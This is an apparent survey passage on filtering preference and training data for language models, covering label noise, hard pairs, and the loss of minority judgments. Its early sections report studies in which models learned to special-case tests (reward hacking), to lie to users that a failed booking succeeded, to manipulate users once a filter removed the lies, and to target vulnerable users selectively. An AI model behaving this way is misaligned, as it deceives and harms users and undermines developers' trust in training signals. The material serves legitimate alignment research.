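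The study collected ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked them by hand. It then removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 146 examples. The model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the instruction stayed in the training prompts, hacking decreased.

The likely cause is the reasoning preceding the honest solutions. Half of these reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. In one example, a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered writing code "to work around the incorrect expectations", then wrote a correct function. Training on such examples without the original instruction taught the model to reason about special cases unprompted, and it sometimes followed that reasoning.

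Readers suspected that the filter had missed some hacks. Azarbal replied that a manual check had found two or three, which were removed, and that the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested testing the proposed cause directly by training on the solutions without the reasoning, which the study had not done.

The result also depends on the starting model. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. For every model, however, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. According to the study, its setup is almost certainly not why leading models hack. In this setup, the cause was at least partly visible in individual samples, so a filter that also checked the reasoning might have worked better.

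### A filter that leaves the incentive in place

In policy training, removing one bad behaviour can lead the model to learn another that earns nearly as much reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users reacted badly when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

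Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and drop any in which it judged the model's behaviour harmful. The trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise this as harmful.

Suppose users approve of 20 percent of honest error messages, 90 percent of lies and 60 percent of attempts to change their minds. Once the filter removes the lies, attempts to change users' minds earn the most approval, so training moves the model toward them. The filter changes which conversations the model learns from, but users still approve of honest error messages least often.

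In two other settings, one in which users asked for support with a harmful habit and one about politics, the filter caught most of the obviously harmful conversations. Training on the borderline conversations that passed was still enough for the model to learn to encourage harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter, including one with a stricter harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Most reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

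The harm could also be easy to overlook. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests showed no difference from the original model. The users were simulated and the screening model was weak by current standards, so the experiment is better evidence of how a filter can fail than of how often a modern one would. Developers do train on this kind of feedback. OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks in the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

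### Telling concentrated harm from diffuse harm

The most direct way to test whether a behaviour's cause is concentrated in certain samples is to compare a run without the samples that a method ranks as most harmful to a run without an equal number of random samples. If the cause is spread evenly, the behaviour falls by about the same small amount in both. The cause of the harmful compliance that Xiao and Aranguri studied in OLMo 2 looks concentrated by this test.

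Adding the suspect samples to otherwise clean data also tests whether they cause the behaviour. In Rosser and Lee's experiments, refusal passed both this test and the removal test. Another check is to keep the prompts and have different models write the responses. If the behaviour changes greatly, as it did for Blank and colleagues, the cause lies in the models that wrote the responses, and no list of prompts will isolate it.

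These tests require retraining, which accounted for most of the time and cost of Rosser and Lee's project. They also depend on the ranking method, because a poor ranking makes behaviour caused by a few samples look as if it came from many. Developers should therefore first check that the method can find similar samples they have planted.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers policy training in which a program checks answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Only the program's verdict affects training, so an accepted response leads to exactly the same rewards, gradients and later responses whether it is right or wrong. No analysis of that record alone, including a better ranking of the samples, can therefore tell which accepted responses were wrong.

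### Changing the source instead of the sample

When sycophancy comes from the contrast between two models, Blank and colleagues recommend generating responses with models that have similar sycophancy rates. In practice, they suggest having a judge choose responses from a large pool of models, as was done for Tülu 3. Developers can measure the candidate models' sycophancy rates before generating any data, which takes far less work than training on the data and then searching it for a cause.

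Closing the large gap in quality between writers would weaken the signal that delta learning uses. This technique lets a model improve by learning the difference between two responses, even when both are weak. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, give an example in which DPO on weak data raised a model's score on GSM8K from 76.0 to 81.5 percent.

The two aims do not always conflict. Blank and colleagues used OLMo-2-32B as the chosen model and OLMo-2-7B as the rejected one, and obtained a sycophancy rate of 11.9 percent with almost the same MMLU accuracy as with the original Qwen models. However, DPO hardly changes MMLU accuracy, so the similar accuracy does not show that the other benefits of delta learning remained. Two models with the same sycophancy rate may differ in other ways, such as how readily they refuse, and the trained model could pick up that difference instead.

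When the training prompt is part of the cause, developers can keep the sample and change the prompt. Azarbal describes a later method, recontextualization, that reverses the setup in the reward hacking study. The model writes its answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a more tolerant instruction. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

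Users need to know more about the outcome when they give feedback. In the booking experiment, they rated the conversation before they could discover that no ticket existed. Asking for the rating after the ticket should have arrived would remove most of the reward for lying, even if a filter could not recognise the lie.

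## What filtering costs in coverage, diversity and minority judgments

A filter that removes bad samples also removes good ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 preference pairs have wrong labels, and a detector catches 80 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the correctly labeled pairs. Deleting every flagged pair lowers the error rate from 10 to 2.4 percent, since 200 wrong labels remain among 8,300 pairs, but it removes 900 correctly labeled pairs along with the 800 mislabeled ones.

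The loss may also fall more heavily on one group. Suppose that 500 of the correct pairs come from people with unusual but sincere judgments, and that the detector flags half of them. The group loses 250 pairs, and its share of the dataset falls from 5 to 3 percent. Filtering removes only 650 of the other 8,500 correct pairs, or about 8 percent. The group's remaining pairs are probably the ones most like everybody else's, so it loses more than half of what made its judgments distinctive.

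### What a close comparison can teach

Filters often flag pairs on which a model is unsure, but these can be the most informative. The Fisher information of a label measures how much it reveals about the margin Δ, and equals the average square of the label's pull on that margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label favours the better response with probability σ(Δ) and then pulls with strength 1 − σ(Δ). Otherwise it pulls the other way with strength σ(Δ). The average square is

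σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))² + (1 − σ(Δ))σ(Δ)² = σ(Δ)σ(−Δ).

The table shows how many labels developers need to estimate a margin with a standard error of 0.2:

| True margin | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 240 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1,400 |

Close comparisons also keep the reward model from exaggerating small differences. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information to choose which pairs to send to annotators, favouring varied comparisons that are not too one-sided.

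It takes many labels to learn which response wins a close comparison. For the estimated reward margin to be two standard errors from zero, developers need about 10 labels when the true margin is 2 and about 1,600 when it is 0.1. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a close pair is useful mainly when the reward model can combine it with many similar pairs.

An even split can also mean that annotators missed an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true margin by an attention factor a, so that the better response wins with probability σ(aΔ). The information per label becomes

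a² σ(aΔ)σ(−aΔ).

For example, two responses may differ by a margin of 4 because one contains a subtle but dangerous error. If a is 0.1, the better response wins only 60 percent of the time, the same rate as with full attention and a true margin of 0.4, but each label carries a hundredth of the information. Labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases, however many are collected in the same way.

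Uneven attention among annotators can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C, but annotators notice the difference between B and C most easily. Suppose the observed margins are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. Most annotators choose correctly in each comparison, yet the best-fitting rewards put B ahead of A by about 0.07. If a filter drops the comparison between A and B as too close, B's lead grows to 0.4.

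### Evidence against hard pairs

The information formula assumes that the model can learn what distinguishes the responses. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset, measured the loss on the other half, and repeated this with different splits. They classed pairs with a high average loss as difficult. Models from different runs learned the pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty is a stable property of a pair.

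Across four models and two datasets, training on the easier pairs beat training on all of them. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, after training on UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| All pairs, suspect labels reversed | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Gao and colleagues took the results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so part of the gap may come from differences in setup. But their own runs on all four models show the same pattern.

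They conclude that most difficult pairs are not labelling errors, partly because reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent did not help. That test is weak because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three-quarters wrong. The comparison between model sizes is better evidence. In tests with Qwen2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion. Labelling errors alone would not explain why a larger model benefits from more of the same pairs.

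A filter tuned for a small model may therefore discard data that a larger one could use. When Gao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model, the ranking helped, but less than the larger model's own ranking did.

### Evidence for hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scored each pair by its implied margin under a Llama 3 model that had already gone through preference training, and kept the 10 percent with the lowest margins. Negative margins counted as low, so the selection could include pairs whose labels the scoring model rejected. The table shows the accuracy of reward models trained on Skywork, a set of 77,000 pairs, on parts of RewardBench:

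| Training pairs | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.9% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Random 10% | 64.3% | 77.8% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| Lowest-margin 10% | 77.9% | 84.5% | 61.4% | 75.9% |

The low-margin pairs worked better than the whole dataset for hard chat questions and safety. But accuracy on reasoning fell by 22 points, slightly more than with random pairs, and most of this loss doesn't show in the overall score. Reasoning accuracy seems to have depended on the quantity or range of the full dataset.

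Qi and colleagues also trained policies with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained on low-margin Skywork pairs won 20.6 percent of comparisons after adjustment for length, compared with 18.1 percent for the policy trained on all the pairs. A policy trained on a random tenth of the pairs won 19.6 percent, so more than half of the gain came from training on less data.

The studies used different scoring models, training models and datasets, and they kept very different shares of the data, so they do not reveal which factor explains the disagreement. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer a partial reconciliation. A pair is most useful, they argue, when a separate reward model sees a clear difference but the policy has not learned it yet. They score each pair by

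|reward model's margin| − |policy's implied margin|.

A pair with margins of 5 and 1 scores 4, while a pair with margins of 5 and 5 scores zero because the policy has nothing left to learn from it. A pair with two small margins also scores near zero. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on the top 40 percent of pairs, ranking pairs by this score worked better than ranking them by either margin alone.

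The absolute values protect against some labelling errors. In one pair, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. The pair scores 0.7 with absolute values, instead of 11.7, which is nearly seven times the average. But the same rule gives a low score to a correct label that contradicts a confident mistake by the policy.

Close comparisons are most likely to help when annotators can see the difference, the model can learn it, and the dataset contains enough similar pairs. If any condition fails, the labels are close to noise for that model. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes a common case in which both responses are harmful. A single language model judge that has to pick one will agree with the recorded label about half the time, so the pair often survives the filter. Several judges tend to split their votes, so the filter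 is more likely to remove the pair.

### Consistent data and varied data

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, compared pairs with large, similar margins to more varied data. They start from the fact that a dataset usually records one choice per pair, as if everyone would make it. If a share p of annotators would choose the preferred response, the squared error in the label's weight is (1 − p)². The error is 0.20 for p = 0.55 and 0.0025 for p = 0.95, so it is smallest when every pair has a clear winner.

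The derivation counts each pair's error separately. If the labels on similar close comparisons split in the right proportions, their errors cancel, and removing those pairs loses information. Lin and colleagues' experiments therefore matter more than the derivation.

They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the size of its margins, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest ones. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset:

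| Training pairs for the reward model | OpenLLaMA 3B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.8% | 80.1% | 64.3% |
| Best random subset | 61.5% | 80.5% | 68.8% |
| Best large-margin subset | 69.9% | 89.8% | 75.0% |

The best large-margin subsets contained 40, 60 and 50 percent of the data. Lin and colleagues picked these sizes after seeing the results, which favours the filter somewhat, but random subsets had the same advantage. Performance generally fell when they kept fewer than half of the pairs, and they suggest this is because the reward model then learns an oversimplified preference.

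The filtered reward models were also more confident than those trained on random subsets, but about equally accurate. One would expect this when a filter removes evidence that some comparisons are close.

*Clean First, Align Later* found that milder filtering worked best, with 20 to 30 percent of the data removed. The best share to remove depends on the dataset, the ranking and the model, as it did for IIF and InfOES on rollouts.

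### Error or disagreement

A filter that treats all disagreement as error will remove real differences of opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, which clearer guidelines or a better interface can reduce, from human label variation, which arises because a task is ambiguous or depends on personal judgment.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how much of each occurs in preference data. They obtained the individual judgments behind MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases with only slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one pair:

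| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several possible meanings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement therefore came from matters that reasonable people can judge differently. The last row includes some real oversights, since an annotator may miss a factual error, but two people may also notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

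Ordinary reward models do not reproduce this disagreement. One trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between responses when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Using small gaps to find strongly divided pairs gave detection scores between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A filter based on these gaps would therefore keep many divisive pairs as if annotators had agreed on them.

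Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of opinions for each response. One of them raised the score for detecting disagreement on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615 while predicting individual preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. It is still a weak detector, but developers could use it to send likely disagreements for review.

Some datasets are filtered for annotator disagreement before developers download them. The original public release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out the samples on which annotators disagreed most.

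Evidence from hate-speech labelling also suggests that dissent is often deliberate. In HateXplain, annotators marked the words that justified their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined disputed posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Annotators who chose different labels marked largely the same words, with an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for those who chose the same label. If they had disagreed because of careless reading, the overlap would probably have been lower.

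### Removing annotators

Filtering by annotator can remove minority opinions even faster than filtering by pair. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods that use unusual labels to identify spammers, people who answer without doing the task. Most spammers' labels were distributed like those of good annotators, so the methods often removed people with minority opinions instead. Removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without making the methods better at finding spammers. The methods worked best when they removed very few people.

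One alternative is to compare annotators with others from a similar background. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) introduces a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability while allowing different groups to have different correct answers. If most members of a group give the same unusual label, the model treats it as that group's judgment, but it treats isolated labels as noise. On artificial data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional methods when groups disagreed systematically. Models trained on the resulting labels also performed better. The method needs information about annotators' backgrounds, which many preference datasets lack.

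Keeping minority labels does not guarantee that they will influence the policy. Suppose that 70 percent of annotators prefer direct advice and 30 percent prefer sympathy, and that the policy initially gives each equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives direct advice 70 percent of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 99.98 percent of the time, even though no labels have been filtered out. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that fitting one reward to everyone's preferences systematically disadvantages minority groups. Developers need a reward that can depend on the user or context, but they cannot train one if a filter has deleted the relevant labels.

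*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual disagreement filter to train a reward model for a minority group. It keeps only the group's pairs where a general reward model disagrees with the label, which leaves between a third and a half of the data. This raises the share of distinctive preferences, but also the share of errors. If a group's 1,000 pairs include 300 unusual preferences and 50 mistakes, and the general model disagrees with exactly those 350 labels, the error rate rises from 5 to 14 percent.

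### How much variety disappears

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, measured the variety that remained after a very strict filter. Mistral-7B wrote 54,236 responses, and three copies of a language model rated their helpfulness, accuracy and conciseness. The filter kept a response only if all three ratings were high or all were low, which left 1,871 responses, or 3.45 percent. The table compares them with a random selection of the same size:

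| | All responses | Random selection | Filtered selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic clusters represented, out of 200 | 200 | 187 | 184 |
| Share of distinct two-word sequences | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| Overlap in wording between responses | 0.382 | 0.401 | 0.414 |

Most of the lost topics disappeared because the selection was small, and the filter removed only three more. But counting clusters can hide large losses within them, since a cluster may still count when only one of its responses remains.

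The trained model's average score on MT-Bench, a test with several kinds of questions, rose from 7.41 to 7.50, compared with 7.10 after training on the random selection, but its mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness rating penalised long derivations and that mathematics, already rare in the prompts, became rarer still. Something other than filtering may also have caused the drop, because ordinary DPO on 10,000 pairs lowered the mathematics score further, to 4.70. Keeping only about 1 percent of responses gave worse results overall than keeping 3.45 percent.

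These measurements describe the training data, but a policy can lose variety even when its data does not. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) measured this for mathematical proofs by comparing the success rate of one attempt with the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. The two measures can favor different models. Suppose one model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while another always solves 50 and solves each of the others on 2 percent of attempts. The first model does better with one attempt, at 60 percent to 51. With 256 attempts, it still solves 60 problems, but the second solves nearly all 100.

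In experiments, GRPO without a KL penalty made single attempts more accurate but reduced the range of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. A KL penalty helped preserve that range. The experiments compared training methods, but a rollout filter that removes unusual correct solutions could also reduce the range of problems the model can solve.

### Smaller curated datasets

A strict filter can discard most of a dataset even when the labels are accurate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) combined 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF and kept only those with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 pairs, or 11.8 percent. In HH-RLHF, 87 percent of the rejected responses were safe, often because annotators had rejected them as less helpful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82 percent of the chosen responses were unsafe, since the label marks only which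 of two responses is safer. The remaining pairs distinguish safe from unsafe answers more clearly, but none of them show which of two safe answers is more useful.

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that training on pairs where ratings of different qualities agree worked better than training on all the data. The discarded pairs include those where one response is better on one quality but worse on another, such as more helpful but less honest. A model may need some of these pairs to learn which quality should take priority.

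*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) selected pairs from five existing preference datasets to build UltraMix, which is about 30 percent smaller than the best-performing of the five. The study also tested its filters separately, including one that removed pairs whose chosen response had a lower reward than the rejected one, and others that selected for quality and type of task. Filtering by quality alone, or by quality and task, generally worked better than filtering by reward alone, but combining all the filters worked best. Agreement between preference labels and rewards is therefore only one part of what makes a dataset useful.

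Small datasets can succeed because large ones contain many near-duplicates, and removing these loses little coverage. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) selected pairs with large margins from those a policy had generated during repeated rounds of DPO, and improved results by about 3 percent with a quarter of the pairs. But the loss of reasoning ability in Qi and colleagues' experiment shows that the average score can stay the same even when filtering removes something the duplicates did not cover.

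### Ways to limit the loss

Developers can set quotas so that a filter removes the same share from each topic. Lin and colleagues used a simple version of this, keeping the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs fixed. When they kept more than half of the data, the resulting policies did not lean toward either objective. They did not run the same filter without the quota, so the experiment does not show how much the quota helped.

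Quotas by annotator group are harder to design, and their effect on reward models is largely untested. Keeping 90 percent of every group's pairs would save 200 of the 250 pairs lost by the group with 500 pairs in the opening example. But if the filter still ranks pairs by how much they contradict the majority, it will remove the group's most distinctive judgments first. Copying the surviving pairs to restore the group's share would not bring those judgments back. Comparing labels within each group, as NUTMEG does, is more likely to preserve them.

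Another approach is to change the training instead of the data. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds fairness constraints to reward model training and reports fairer results, with the model still ranking responses accurately. It also warns that filtering data beforehand can leave disparities in place.

Down-weighting lets doubtful pairs keep some influence. If each flagged pair in the opening example gets a quarter of the normal weight instead of being removed, wrong labels make up 4.6 percent of the total weight rather than 2.4 percent, and the group with unusual judgments keeps the equivalent of about 313 pairs rather than 250. Loss corrections for noisy labels can also down-weight suspect pairs, but tests of these corrections mostly used artificially flipped labels, so the results do not show how well sincere dissent survives.

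A second label can separate many mistakes from correct labels. Suppose that developers send all 1,700 flagged pairs to a second annotator who is right 90 percent of the time, and delete a pair only if the two labels differ:

| Treatment of flagged pairs | Pairs left | Error rate | Correct pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 10,000 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Delete all | 8,300 | 2.4% | 900 |
| Delete if a second label differs | 9,190 | 3.0% | 90 |

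This requires 1,700 extra labels, saves 810 correct pairs and leaves the error rate only slightly higher. The calculation assumes that both annotators would agree on the right answer. If only one in five people shares the unusual group's judgments, a randomly chosen second annotator would reject about 200 of its 250 flagged pairs. Developers could instead ask the original annotator, or someone from the same group, to check the label.

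More labels also help distinguish a mistake from a minority view. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only examples with at least four annotators, because a single dissenting label may be a wrong click. It cites an estimate that two random mistakes on the same example might be 100 times less likely than one. This estimate supports collecting more labels for disputed pairs, but it does not show whether doing so improves a trained model. Measuring opinion precisely for every pair would be too expensive, since Lin and colleagues calculate that a close comparison needs 97 labels to estimate an even split to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

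The second annotator also needs enough time and information. If both annotators miss the same subtle error, their agreement makes a bad label look reliable. Xing recommends helping people notice important differences rather than just collecting more labels.

Developers can check coverage by comparing the share of pairs that the filter removes from each topic, language, response type and annotator group. In the opening example, this comparison would show removal rates of 50 percent for one group and 8 percent for the other correct pairs, if the dataset records who labelled each pair. Developers can then read a sample of the deleted pairs from the most affected groups to see whether the filter removed mistakes or unpopular opinions.

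Sample counts don't measure what the model has lost, so developers also need to train with and without the filter and compare results for each group and topic. Rare categories need enough test questions for this comparison to detect a loss. With 50 questions, an accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so even a serious loss could be mistaken for random variation. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points.
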